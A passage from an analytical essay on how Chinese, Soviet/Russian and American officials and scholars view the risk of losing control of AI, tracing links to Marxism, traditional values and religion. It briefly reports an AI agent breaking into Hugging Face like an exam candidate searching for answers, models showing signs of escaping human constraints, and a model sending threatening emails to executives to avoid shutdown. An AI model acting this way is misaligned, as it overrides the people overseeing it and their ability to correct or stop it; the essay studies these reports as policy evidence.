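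The editors invited three scholars to contribute and offered their views for readers' reference, so the feature is not a Party ruling. Wang Xiaowei, who follows Yang, finds something closer to a warning in Marx. He quotes Marx's remark that nature builds no machines and that they are organs of the human brain made by human hands. He adds that Marx saw technology as more than a way to raise efficiency. Under capitalism, machines can become a means of dominating people, and Wang wants to return them to the control of society as a whole. He also worries that AI is taking over people's judgement as it enters daily life, which resembles the passive form of loss of control. A Marxist need not believe that machines have minds to fear that their owners will use them to dominate people.

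### Scholars who leave the question open

In July 2026 Xi asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think. The following month *Qunzhong*, the journal of the Party committee of Jiangsu province, published scholars' answers to this and related questions. Tang Shiqi, dean of the School of International Studies at Peking University, answered the question about thinking machines in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the Question of the Times on AI") (Tang, 2026). His answer differs greatly from Yang's.

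Tang concedes that AI already surpasses the strongest human brain at logical thought, which people have long believed sets them above other species. For now, he writes, AI lacks intuition that goes beyond logic, as well as morality, emotion and a sense of beauty, which people acquire only by living among one another. But he leaves open whether only humans will ever have these. He reasons that AI learns from what people have written, so in principle it should be able to think whatever they can think. And if human feelings are chemical reactions and nerve signals, AI should be able to feel whatever people feel. He allows that this could be wrong, because having a body may make human thought different or because the human spirit may contain something that reason has never understood.

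This is a conditional form of physicalism, since Tang does not assert that feelings are only chemistry. He is more worried than Yang, though not about the possibility of machine feeling. He sees AI as a mirror of human intelligence, trained on the record of a world that still contains deceit, plunder and war. He expects relations between people and AI to be complicated and dangerous until people treat one another humanely. He also asks whether people can keep their dominant position at all, which is the anxiety Turing suspected behind the theological objection. His remedy, which gives governments little to do, is for people to learn to live first with one another and then with AI as an assistant, partner and critic.

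In October, the Chinese military's website, China Military Online, published *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？* ("Can AI Gain Subjectivity and Truly Surpass Humans?"), a reprint of an interview with the philosopher Zhao Tingyang from *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper aimed at intellectuals. Zhao works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and was not speaking for the armed forces, although the military website makes his view look more official than it is.

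"This time the wolf has really come," Zhao says. He defines superintelligence as an AI that has become an independent subject, with self-awareness, systematic knowledge, creativity and what he calls reflexivity, the ability to examine and question its own way of thinking. He thinks the decisive break will not come without reflexivity, however much computing power AI has, and people do not know how their own reflexivity arises. His definition leaves out a machine that could outmanoeuvre everyone without reflecting on its own thought, a case that matters for control.

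Zhao thinks AI will probably not exterminate people, and he attributes the fear to an old dread of demons and monsters. He also argues that an AI which destroyed humanity would lose its richest source of ideas and be "bored to death". That argument works only if the machine has a mind, so belief in machine minds can also lower concern. It also implies that a system that cannot get bored would be more dangerous.

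Yet Zhao asks for more restraint than Xi or the *Qiushi* writers do. He says that since the invention of nuclear weapons people have been creating technologies they cannot control, which he considers irrational. He would develop only specialist AI, such as systems for mathematics or engineering, and no AGI. His main fear is that a subject higher than ourselves would leave human life without meaning. This is a secular form of the protection hypothesis, although Zhao thinks humans could lose their uniqueness.

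### Party theory and the encyclical

On 25 May 2026, the day the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Central Party School's newspaper *Study Times* carried a long essay on AI by Zhang Donggang, the Party secretary of Renmin University. Massimo Introvigne, an Italian sociologist of religion and an open critic of the Party, compared the two texts. In his reading, Pope Leo judges technology by whether it serves the human person, while Zhang judges it by whether it serves the Party's ideological project and writes about productive forces rather than persons. He also points out that Zhang does not mention surveillance, a danger Leo names and one of the Chinese state's very large-scale uses of AI. The omission is telling, but Zhang was writing about how China should build its own system of knowledge, so he had less reason to raise surveillance than a pope writing about human dignity.

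The two traditions largely agree about machine minds. Leo and Yang both deny that AI has consciousness or a conscience, and describe it as a statistical product of human work. They differ over what makes people special. Leo does not base human dignity on ability. A Marxist who finds human distinctiveness in creative labour is in a weaker position, because a machine might one day do that labour too. Yang avoids this problem by saying what AI is without setting a limit on what it will produce.

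The traditions also give different reasons to hurry or wait. Daniel Bell, a political theorist who works in China, describes the country's mainstream political culture as a blend of Marxist and Confucian ideals. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) explains that in the communist ideal, advanced machinery does the work society needs, which frees people for creative work. The Confucian ideal adds humane relations, starting with the family. If machines are to free people from drudgery, there is a moral objection to delaying them, so a Party theorist has a doctrinal reason to resist the slower pace that Leo wants.

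Wang and Leo have similar views on power. Both fear that those who own the machines will use them to dominate everyone else, and both want society to have more control. But they are arguing about who should control AI, and they assume that somebody can. The Chinese writers who question that assumption mostly write about security.

### From a technical framework to Xi's speech

TC260, the committee that drafts China's national cybersecurity standards, wrote the country's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose second version appeared in 2025. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* reports that the framework explicitly names rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself without permission, and help with building weapons of mass destruction as key safety concerns. Cao Jianfeng, a law professor at Shenzhen University writing in the same feature as Tang, notes that the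 second version added the idea of value alignment. TC260 has technical authority but little political influence. Its framework recommends risk management but, as guidance, contains no penalties for companies that ignore it.

China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan also put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* takes this as a sign that officials think AI could soon cause mass casualties. That may be right, but an "AI security incident" could just as well be a cyberattack that people carry out with AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so such phrases are hard to interpret. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from Western ones.

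Xi's words carry the most authority. At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly "measures to prevent loss of control" must improve. The first of his four proposals to other governments was for openness and innovation, and the second was for greater awareness of risk and for safe, controllable AI. The other two concerned exchange between civilisations and global governance. In the passages that Party writers quote, Xi does not say how AI might escape control, how likely that is or how bad it would be.

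His readers can therefore read the phrase loosely. Du Yanyong quotes it in the *Qunzhong* feature, then discusses chatbots that flatter their users, companies that put profit before the public good, and the right degree of regulation. These are real problems, but a chatbot that flatters its users is still under human control. Xi's speech puts China only on the second step of the scale, "names it".

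### A website commentary on machines without malice

A week after the speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary that was far more specific about the danger. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?") (Zhong, 2026) responds to the July break-in at Hugging Face and compares OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who leaves the hall to search the teacher's office for the answers. It is signed Zhong Yan, with no post or institution given, and website commentaries rank below articles in the printed journal.

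Zhong then asks whether the AI knew it was doing wrong, and answers with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would keep taking land, energy and raw materials without any malice, an extreme case of instrumental convergence. Zhong doesn't find the lack of malice comforting. If a strong enough system keeps pursuing a goal and has enough tools, its developers could check that all its statements are safe and still not know whether its actions are. Hundreds or thousands of small, harmless-looking steps could add up to a course of action that no designer imagined.

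Zhong's commentary, published in the Party's own press, is a direct answer to the dismissal hypothesis. Zhong agrees with Yang that the machine means no harm, but concludes that it can still be dangerous. The commentary also reports expert disagreement fairly, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI gets completely out of control and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's reply that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with the growing number who consider the risk real.

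Zhong's requests are modest by comparison. Leading companies should develop AI prudently and build guardrails into their models. Agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, and their actions should be traceable. Zhong insists that AI always remain under human control, but rejects any refusal to develop or use it. Zhong blames the incident on the American preference for letting the market lead, and criticises the European Union for strict regulation that hampers innovation. Zhong does not consider that a Chinese company could have the same kind of accident.

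### The November essay in Qiushi

Four months later, the printed journal published a much stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing (2026) wrote on 16 November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect, and that there might even be major risks to human survival. The byline, Qing Yuan, again gives no post or institution.

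The warning is one sentence in a long essay. It ends a list that includes deepfakes, attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons, and Qing introduces it as more alarming than the rest. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

Some Chinese readers take the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, to mean an "intelligence burst", which might only be a period of rapid progress. The technical meaning is an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving themselves or their successors. The context favours the technical meaning, because Qing has already written that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution and that nobody can easily predict the limits of their abilities. The translation makes little difference to the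 rest of the sentence, in which AI has goals of its own and people may not survive.

jacquesthibs also records a more cautious reading, that the essay expresses the journal's own view and doesn't signal a change of policy. The essay's proposed remedies support this reading. Yang asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response in June. Zhong asked for the same measures in July, and Qing repeated Zhong's version almost word for word in November, including the line about keeping AI "always under human control". Over those five months, the danger they described grew from public confusion about AI to a possible threat to human survival, but the official remedies hardly changed.

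Qing calls for red lines without saying what they would forbid, and wants room for industry to experiment. Qing does not call for a slowdown or mention what Chinese laboratories are building. Qing suggests starting international cooperation with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Although Qing regrets that countries have made little progress on joint risk assessment, these first subjects do not include the danger that might threaten human survival. That omission is hard to reconcile with Qing's description of this danger as the most alarming.

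On 27 November, the journal's website published a digest, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"), which repeated the warning in full, left out the remedies and linked to the original essay. The warning is therefore unlikely to have been a single writer's slip, though repeating it does not make it government policy.

The essay moves China to the third step of the scale, "calls it grave", if the Central Committee's own journal counts as an official body. A speech by Xi in the same terms would remove any doubt. The case for the fourth step is weaker. Cao notes that the Cybersecurity Law now has an article on AI that requires risk monitoring and assessment, and Du mentions trial rules from March 2026 in which ten government departments require expert ethics reviews for listed AI activities. These rules have some force, but neither writer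 describes them as aimed at AI that escapes control.

### Laboratories and officials on superintelligence

Chinese laboratories are working towards AI that improves itself, a process that Qing warns could threaten human survival if it ran out of control. The laboratories' leaders talk about it as ordinary engineering. According to jacquesthibs, the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

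The same writer has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That would explain the difference in tone, since people who expect AI to go little further than human level have less reason to fear losing control of it. But this is one observer's impression, and attitudes in the industry could change quickly, as they have begun to in the West.

Officials have no common view either. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, who said that large models were overhyped and still some way from being real tools of production. In July 2025 Xi himself asked whether every province needed to develop AI, though his concern was wasteful duplication. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators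 and Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, "Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"). In September the foreign ministry politely avoided taking a position, saying that it "attaches importance" to President Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence" (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*).

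Some senior scientists have been more alarmed than either group. Fu reports that Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, spoke in 2025 of "existential risks" from large language models. Yao gave the example of a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down. In 2023, Zeng had already expressed fear that AGI would surpass human intelligence.

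The evidence is thin because the remarks are scattered across different years, and Sun spoke well before the events of summer 2026. The disagreement appears to be about how capable AI will become and how soon. Sun doubted the usefulness of existing models, and his doubts did not depend on a theory of labour or consciousness.

### Marxism, regime stability or rivalry

The people who issue the warnings rarely argue from Marxist ideas about human uniqueness, which is evidence against those ideas being the cause. Qing uses the Party's economic vocabulary when writing about growth, including "new quality productive forces", the current slogan for advanced industry, but not in the sentence about human survival. Xi speaks of machines that "begin to think", and Qing repeats the phrase. It may be only a figure of speech, but the Vatican's departments took care in 2025 to deny that AI thinks, and Xi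 evidently saw no need to. The timing also counts against doctrine as the cause, because the language about the danger in the Party's journal became much stronger between 2025 and November 2026, while the Party remained just as Marxist.

Marxism could have more influence on whom the writers blame. Zhong faults a system that lets the market lead, and Wang's reading of Marx gives a reason to distrust machines that serve capital. But a consistent Marxist complaint should also apply to Chinese companies that seek profit, such as Tencent. Du's complaint that technology companies chase profit applies to firms anywhere. Zhong criticises only Americans and Europeans, and rivalry explains this better than Marxism does.

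Rivalry also explains China's refusal to slow down. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Beijing has dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Qing complains of export controls and closed groups of states, and cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share of large models at 87 per cent. A government that thinks it is behind has good reason to describe frontier AI as dangerous and ask for a larger say in governing it, for instance through the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Qing praises.

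The refusal may have older causes. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) traces China's approach to AI to its long habit of treating science as a main means of development and state-building. A government with that history would be reluctant to halt a promising technology even without an American rival or a Marxist theory of tools.

Rivalry and development do not fully explain the November essay. A writer who only wanted to embarrass American companies could have stopped at cyberattacks and poor regulation, as Zhong nearly did. The essay's warning that AI might threaten human survival supports the case for a slowdown, which Beijing rejects, so it is better evidence of real concern than the passages about export controls.

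Regime stability best explains another official text, an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) adds that he did not mention human extinction. His first concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability, and his second was cyber threats. Chen is a serving minister and wrote after the summer's events, so his priorities are a useful check on any reading of China that relies on *Qiushi* alone. They are also what one would expect from the head of a ministry whose job is to protect the regime.

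Concern for the regime and concern about loss of control overlap, because an AI that no human controls is also one that the Party does not control. The demand to keep AI "always under human control" serves both purposes, so its wording cannot show which concern is behind it. Binding rules could give better evidence. Limits on what chatbots may say about politics would fit Chen's concerns, and restrictions on foreign models would fit the rivalry. Neither Zhong nor Qing proposes a limit on self-training models of the kind Zhipu plans. Such a limit would be much harder to explain by censorship or rivalry, since it would do little for censorship and would hold back Chinese companies.

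## The Soviet Union and Russia: one state under two official worldviews

In China, official language about the danger of losing control of AI grew stronger while the Party's doctrine stayed the same. In Russia the doctrine itself changed, which allows the opposite comparison. Until 1991 the Soviet Communist Party imposed Marxist materialism on every university and research institute. The Russian government that followed inherited the nuclear weapons and most of the laboratories, and it still measures itself against the United States, but it now promotes "traditional values" that place the spiritual above the material. If a state's view of human beings shapes how it sees the risk from machines, Russia's view of that risk should have changed too.

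### The campaign against cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. He argued that animals and machines steer themselves in the same way, by taking in information, acting, and using the result to correct the next action. From 1950, Soviet journalists and philosophers attacked the comparison as an American fraud. In 1954 a philosophical dictionary still called cybernetics "a reactionary pseudoscience", in an entry reproduced in *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*.

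Soviet philosophers drew on Friedrich Engels to reconcile this hostility with materialism. If the brain is only matter, a machine might be able to do some of its work. But Engels had ranked the processes of nature from mechanical motion up through chemistry and life to human society, and held that the lower levels do not explain the higher. On this view, thinking belongs near the top, and explaining it by circuits is the mistake Marxists call mechanism. The critics also accused Wiener of the opposite mistake, because he had written that information is neither matter nor energy, which sounded to them like another name for spirit.

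The critics' claim of human uniqueness did not depend on a soul. It was about the nature of machines, but the danger they saw was that machines would obey the wrong class. According to the dictionary entry, cybernetics showed the inhumanity of the bourgeois worldview, which wanted to turn workers into "an extension of the machine" and an instrument of war. The compilers added that imperialists dreamed of replacing thinking people, who fight for their own interests, with machines. On this view, a machine appealed to the capitalist because it would never go on strike. The entry does not mention the possibility that a machine might obey nobody.

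Meanwhile the state was paying for computers. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, Ekaterina Shkabara and Lev Dashevskii helped build the first Soviet computer while the newspapers made their subject taboo. The government wanted scientists both to "criticize and destroy" Western science and to "overtake and surpass" it. The historian Slava Gerovitch's *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* describes how some scholars responded by translating their theories into political language, while others drew a sharp line between ideology and the supposedly neutral content of science. Computer builders mostly took the second approach, describing computers as "mathematical machines" that calculated and avoiding any mention of thinking.

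The Soviet state denied that machines could think, but it wanted as many computers as its engineers could build. Its claim that humans are unique did not lead it to underrate what computers could do for its missile and nuclear programmes. This is only weak evidence against the dismissal hypothesis, because the computers were doing fast arithmetic, which does not make a machine a threat.

### The rehabilitation of 1955

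In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, the leading Soviet philosophy journal printed a defence of cybernetics by the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov and the military engineer Anatoly Kitov. In *Soviet Cybernetics*, Flores (2022) introduces an English translation of the article, calling it the first positive treatment of the subject in the Soviet scientific press and naming Kitov as its main author. Kitov had read Wiener in the closed library of a military design bureau, and Sobolev had worked on the atomic bomb, so philosophers could not easily accuse them of serving the Americans.

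The three presented cybernetics as a theory of information, computers and automatic control. They argued that its comparison between machines and nervous systems concerned only how each handles signals and did not deny the differences in what they are made of and how they came to exist, so a good Marxist could accept it. In their view, the critics had mistaken a technical science for the philosophy that some Westerners had attached to it.

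Official opinion then reversed. The Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics in 1959, and the Party added the subject to its programme in 1961. The slogan of those years was "science in the service of communism", according to Penguin Random House's summary of Gerovitch's book *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*.

Military need made the change possible but does not explain its timing, since the armed forces had wanted computers throughout the campaign. The new leadership made it much safer to contradict the ideologists. Gerovitch also attributes much of the change to scientists, who used cybernetics to challenge the way Stalin's officials had run science. Materialism does not explain the change, because both sides were materialists. Within about six years, the doctrine on what a machine could be had changed greatly to suit the state and its scientists, although everyone still claimed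 to derive it from the same worldview.

Kitov soon reached the limits of the new tolerance. In 1959 he proposed that the armed forces share a national network of computers with civilian planners. Generals who welcomed the computers did not want anyone else running them, and Kitov lost his post and his Party membership.

### Kolmogorov and Ilyenkov on machines that think

On 6 April 1961 Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the century's great mathematicians, gave a lecture at Moscow State University called "Automata and Life". He claimed much more than the 1955 article, which had carefully limited its claim to a likeness of function.

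Kolmogorov began with Engels's description of life as the way proteins exist, which fitted what was known in the nineteenth century. But creatures on another planet might be made of something else, and we would still want to call them alive. Kolmogorov therefore argued that a good definition must describe how a living thing is organised, whatever its material. If so, a machine that reproduced the whole of that organisation would be alive, and one that reproduced the organisation of a thinking being would think. Materialists already hold that life arose from lifeless matter and that consciousness has a material basis. To reject Kolmogorov's conclusion, they would have to name something in a person besides matter and its organisation, which would contradict their materialism.

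The lecture met with much sympathy and fierce resistance. Opponents objected that consciousness had developed only in living creatures. Defenders of the cybernetic view replied that this treated a single case on Earth as a law of the universe, a provincialism that Engels had mocked. Kolmogorov did not think such machines were near. He said a machine could not write verse like a great poet's without a model of the whole culture in which poets grow up.

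The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov attacked the whole idea from a position close to that concession. He did not speak for the old guard, and in 1955 the university had barred him from teaching because of his unorthodox view that philosophy is the science of thinking. According to *The passionate logic of Evald Ilyenkov* (2020), he refused to reduce thinking to matter or to locate it solely inside an individual's head. He held that the person thinks, rather than the brain, and does so with the brain's help, as a member of a society, using things that other people have made.

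Ilyenkov found support for this in his work helping to educate deaf-blind children. Such a child has a complete human brain, but begins to think like other people only when a teacher guides its hand through shared activities such as eating with a spoon. An engineer who copied the brain would therefore have copied the organ but not the activity that makes it think. A real artificial mind would need a place in human society or a society of machines.

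Ilyenkov's argument is a serious answer to Kolmogorov about what thinking is, because it explains thinking by something besides the organisation of one brain and remains Marxist. It supports much weaker conclusions about capability. A language model learns from the written record of human activity without having taken part in any of it, and we cannot predict from the argument how much a system can do on that basis. Philosophers still dispute Ilyenkov's position. In *The philosophical disability of reason*, Keti Chukhrov takes up his critique of machine intelligence and sets out the opposing view of Reza Negarestani, who holds that something other than a human being could realise whatever makes human thought significant.

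Ilyenkov did see a danger in computers. Blunden (2019), in *Re: New book on Ilyenkov*, quotes his remark that Hegel's deified idea was "more humane than the newest deity on the altar", by which he meant the worship of cybernetics. He feared that people would worship something they had made and let it decide questions they should decide themselves. This resembles passive loss of control, except that people would give up their authority out of reverence, without any pressure from the machine.

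When Soviet officials discussed control, they usually meant control by machines. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, traces the Academy's AI research of the 1970s and 1980s back to the cybernetics debates and places it in a larger movement to make Soviet government more rational. In her subtitle, she asks whether a machine that cannot think can control. This possibility attracted planners, because a machine without a mind of its own seemed suited to serving people who had to manage an entire economy.

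### Traditional values in place of Marxism

Russia's 1993 constitution forbids any compulsory state ideology, so the new worldview is less binding than Marxism was. President Vladimir Putin nevertheless gave it an official text in November 2022, when he issued a decree listing the traditional values that the state must protect. They include human dignity, patriotism, the strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The priority of the spiritual reverses Soviet doctrine, though the list also includes creative labour, which would have fitted that doctrine well.

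The list contains nothing on whether machines can think or escape control. The decree identifies the threats to these values as extremists, hostile foreign states and certain media and corporations, all of them people or organizations run by people.

The Russian Orthodox Church supplies much of the religious background. In 2008 its bishops set out their teaching that human dignity comes from God's creation of people in his image. Pope Leo bases dignity on the same belief, but the bishops, unlike him, teach that people preserve and increase it only by living morally. In both teachings, dignity does not depend on being cleverer than a machine. The bishops wrote long before today's AI and did not consider it.

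Patriarch Kirill, who heads the Church, came closer to the subject in a televised interview at Christmas 2019. He warned that dependence on phones and the internet was preparing the way for the Antichrist, a figure who would head the worldwide network and control the human race. Kirill was warning about domination by whoever controls the network, so his remarks don't count as concern about loss of control, though they sound similar.

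### The national strategy

Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy in October 2019. The strategy mentions "strong" AI, which could think, adapt and solve varied problems as a person does, and says that creating it might have negative as well as positive consequences. It attributes the negative ones to the social and technological changes that accompany AI. This wording is broad enough to cover almost anything, but it does not say that a system might escape its operators' control. Although the state was growing more attached to spiritual values, its officials wrote of a thinking machine as an ordinary research goal, a view Kolmogorov would have accepted.

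The amended strategy, which runs until 2030, followed in February 2024. When Putin announced it the previous November, the first change he named was more research on generative AI and large language models, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. HSE, a Moscow university, reports that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko described the strategy's main purposes as support for research and leadership in creating AI and using it widely. These aims suit a state that wants to catch up, and none of them concerns keeping control of the AI it develops.

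On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed an updated AI strategy that would run to 2036. Balakirev (2026), in *Putin Proposed Updating Russia's AI Strategy to 2036*, quotes him as saying that to lead in AI, a country must build advanced systems and also get people and autonomous systems to work together as harmoniously as possible. He wants to reorganise management, production, the economy and social services for this purpose. Such a plan would give AI more of the access that Bengio and colleagues count among the conditions for loss of control. The proposal, as Balakirev reports it, does not address that risk.

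### Putin on AI, 2025–2026

In his best-known remark on AI, Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in the field "will become the ruler of the world". *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) treats this as a lasting outlook, and his 2025 speeches support that reading. In November 2025 he said leading countries were competing for their own language models, according to TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*. At the same conference he said Russia could not accept critical dependence on other people's systems, and called this a matter of "value-based sovereignty", in the words of Sputnik International's *Russia cannot be dependent on foreign AI networks* (2025). In April 2026 he met officials in the Kremlin to discuss AI in national defence and demanded products that were as sovereign as possible, according to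 www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026).

In August 2026, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, Putin asked young scientists in Novosibirsk what threats AI might create. A student told him he had nothing to fear, and he answered with a smile that he had never been afraid of anything. RT's *Putin Said He Does Not Fear Threats from AI* (2026) presented this joke as a statement of policy, but the reply is less informative than the fact that he raised the question himself.

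Putin came closest to describing loss of control on 1 October at the Valdai Club, an annual meeting with foreign-policy experts. Zamakhina (2026), in *Putin Warned of the Danger of Digital Totalitarianism*, quotes him as saying that AI was already making decisions itself, "based on its own understanding of expediency", in both civilian and military use. He expected algorithms to take on more and more responsibility. He was crediting machines with judgement of their own, which the Soviet critics of cybernetics would never have done. But he did not say that people might be unable to overrule such machines. He warned of a digital totalitarianism that people would impose, using algorithms tuned to their own interests.

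At the same meeting he compared the brain with AI, citing figures from experts. According to Ilyina (2026), in *Putin Answered Whether He Uses AI*, he said that an AI system has about 5 trillion connections and the human cortex some 1,000 trillion, and that a brain runs on 20 watts while AI needs the output of a nuclear or hydroelectric plant. He said that AI's advantages were its larger active knowledge and its speed. He also said that the final decision must always rest with a human being, and that AI can and should serve as a tool, "at least for today".

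Putin compares brain and machine by counting connections and watts, which a leader reasoning from the priority of the spiritual would hardly do. He treats the difference as one of size and efficiency, and engineers can reduce the gap in both. His qualification about today also suggests that he isn't reasoning from that priority, because it limits his claim to current machines. Ilyenkov thought a computer was a tool because of what thinking is, so no later model could change that. Putin did say in his opening speech that the changes under way in the world affect the "biological and moral" essence of man, as Mishina (2026) reports in *The World at a Turning Point*. The phrase would fit the protection hypothesis, but he applied it to global change in general and drew no conclusion from it about controlling AI.

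He also called the limits on AI in the security field "a question of humanity's survival", according to *AI on the Battlefield May Decide the Fate of Humanity* (Bakumchenko, 2026). This sentence doesn't put Russia on the third step of the scale, although it would if taken alone. The rest of the passage is about weapons that grow more destructive as AI makes them more effective, and grave warnings about weapons don't qualify. The statement also required little of Russia, which has resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons.

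By late November Putin had returned to the idea of AI as a tool. He told the same annual conference at which he had spoken in 2025 that, with more autonomy and with AI agents, AI could become an even more powerful instrument in human hands, for creation or for harm. RIA Novosti's *AI Could Become an Even More Powerful Weapon in Human Hands* (2026) has *oruzhie* ("weapon") in its headline where he had said *orudie* ("tool"), but both words imply a human user. Putin presents growing autonomy as strengthening human control, whereas many researchers think it might weaken that control.

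He added that Russia must set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models, according to RT's *Russia Must Itself Control the Safety of Its AI Models* (2026). Infox's *Without AI, Life Will Soon Be Impossible* (2026) reports that he wants sovereign AI because a model may have learned foreign values. Here the doctrine of traditional values does affect AI policy, since it gives officials another reason to distrust American and other foreign systems. Like Pope Leo's criticism of alignment, the fear of foreign values depends on the assumption that a model faithfully carries its trainers' values.

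The clearest Russian statement on control came from the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In September he told Sputnik that people would find AI increasingly hard to control and should therefore entrust the job to another AI model (Sputnik Serbia, *Will Humans No Longer Control AI?*, 2026). He described the problem without referring to souls, labour or consciousness. His remedy is less convincing, because someone would still have to check the second model. Although he heads a state academy, his interview is not state policy.

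I place Russia at the very bottom of the second step, "names it", because of Putin's Valdai remark and the Academy president's warning. A stricter reader would leave it on the first step, and I find no good case for placing it higher than the second. RT's *Putin Called Safety the Main Condition for Developing AI* (2026) reports that, after meeting Presidents Trump and Xi on 19 November, Putin said all three broadly agreed on the need to prevent security threats from certain uses of AI. Such threats come from the users of AI rather than from AI itself.

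### Whether the perception of risk changed with the worldview

The state's main fear, about who owns the machines, hardly changed when its official worldview shifted from materialism to the priority of the spiritual. Soviet writers in the early 1950s feared machines in the hands of American capitalists, and Russian officials now fear dependence on machines that foreign companies and governments control. In both periods the government wanted computers for defence and worried about falling behind. The interest explanation predicts this continuity when a country's worldview changes but its rivalry with the United States continues.

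The comparison has weaknesses. No machine in 1955 could escape human control, so the Soviet record contains no real judgment of that risk to compare with today's. The leaders' own worldview may also have changed little. Putin studied in the 1970s, when every Soviet student had to pass courses in Marxism-Leninism, and we cannot tell from a decree on spiritual values what he believes about minds. Most of his recent statements reach us through state media or pro-government outlets, whose editors choose what to quote.

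The timing offers a little evidence about what prompted Putin's remarks on machines that decide for themselves. He made them in the autumn of 2026, thirty-five years after the end of Soviet materialism and nearly four years after the decree on traditional values. The events at OpenAI that summer are a more obvious prompt than either.

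## The United States: religious arguments for and against restraint

Russia's fears about machines stayed much the same after its official worldview changed. The United States has no official worldview, since its constitution forbids an established church, but its politicians talk about God more freely than those of most rich democracies. They also disagree about AI in public, often with members of their own church. Researchers can therefore compare individuals who serve in the same government, face the same rivalry with China and oversee the same companies.

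### Vance, from Paris to the encyclical

Vice-President JD Vance became a Catholic in 2019 and was a venture capitalist with close ties to the technology industry before entering politics. On 11 February 2025 he told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". The four priorities he set out did not include keeping control of AI. According to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), they were making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and seeing that workers gain from growth.

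The best-known line of Vance's speech dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The Washington Times (2025) also quotes the next sentence, where Vance said the way to win the future was to build power plants and chip factories. The Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports his warning that regulation could cripple the industry. These are arguments about competition. Under the dismissal hypothesis, we would expect him to claim that a machine without a soul is harmless, but the reports contain no such claim.

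Three months later, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vance whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked what would happen if America paused and China did not. He feared that Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI. This is better evidence than the Paris speech because Douthat asked him about the risk directly. Vance did not deny the risk, but he worried more about Chinese AI.

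In the same interview Vance said that the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI, and he returned to the idea when *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared. *Vance says Pope Leo's new encyclical 'sounds very profound'* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Vance had read only "bits and pieces" of it. He said that moral principles never change but their application must, and gave just war doctrine as an example. *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026) adds his prediction that "if we make it through this successfully", the moral leadership of the pope and the Church will be a large part of the reason. That forecast is surprisingly uncertain for the man who gave the Paris speech. But Vance looked for restraint to the Church, which has no power to regulate AI, and his reported praise did not extend to Leo's request for a politics able to slow AI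 down.

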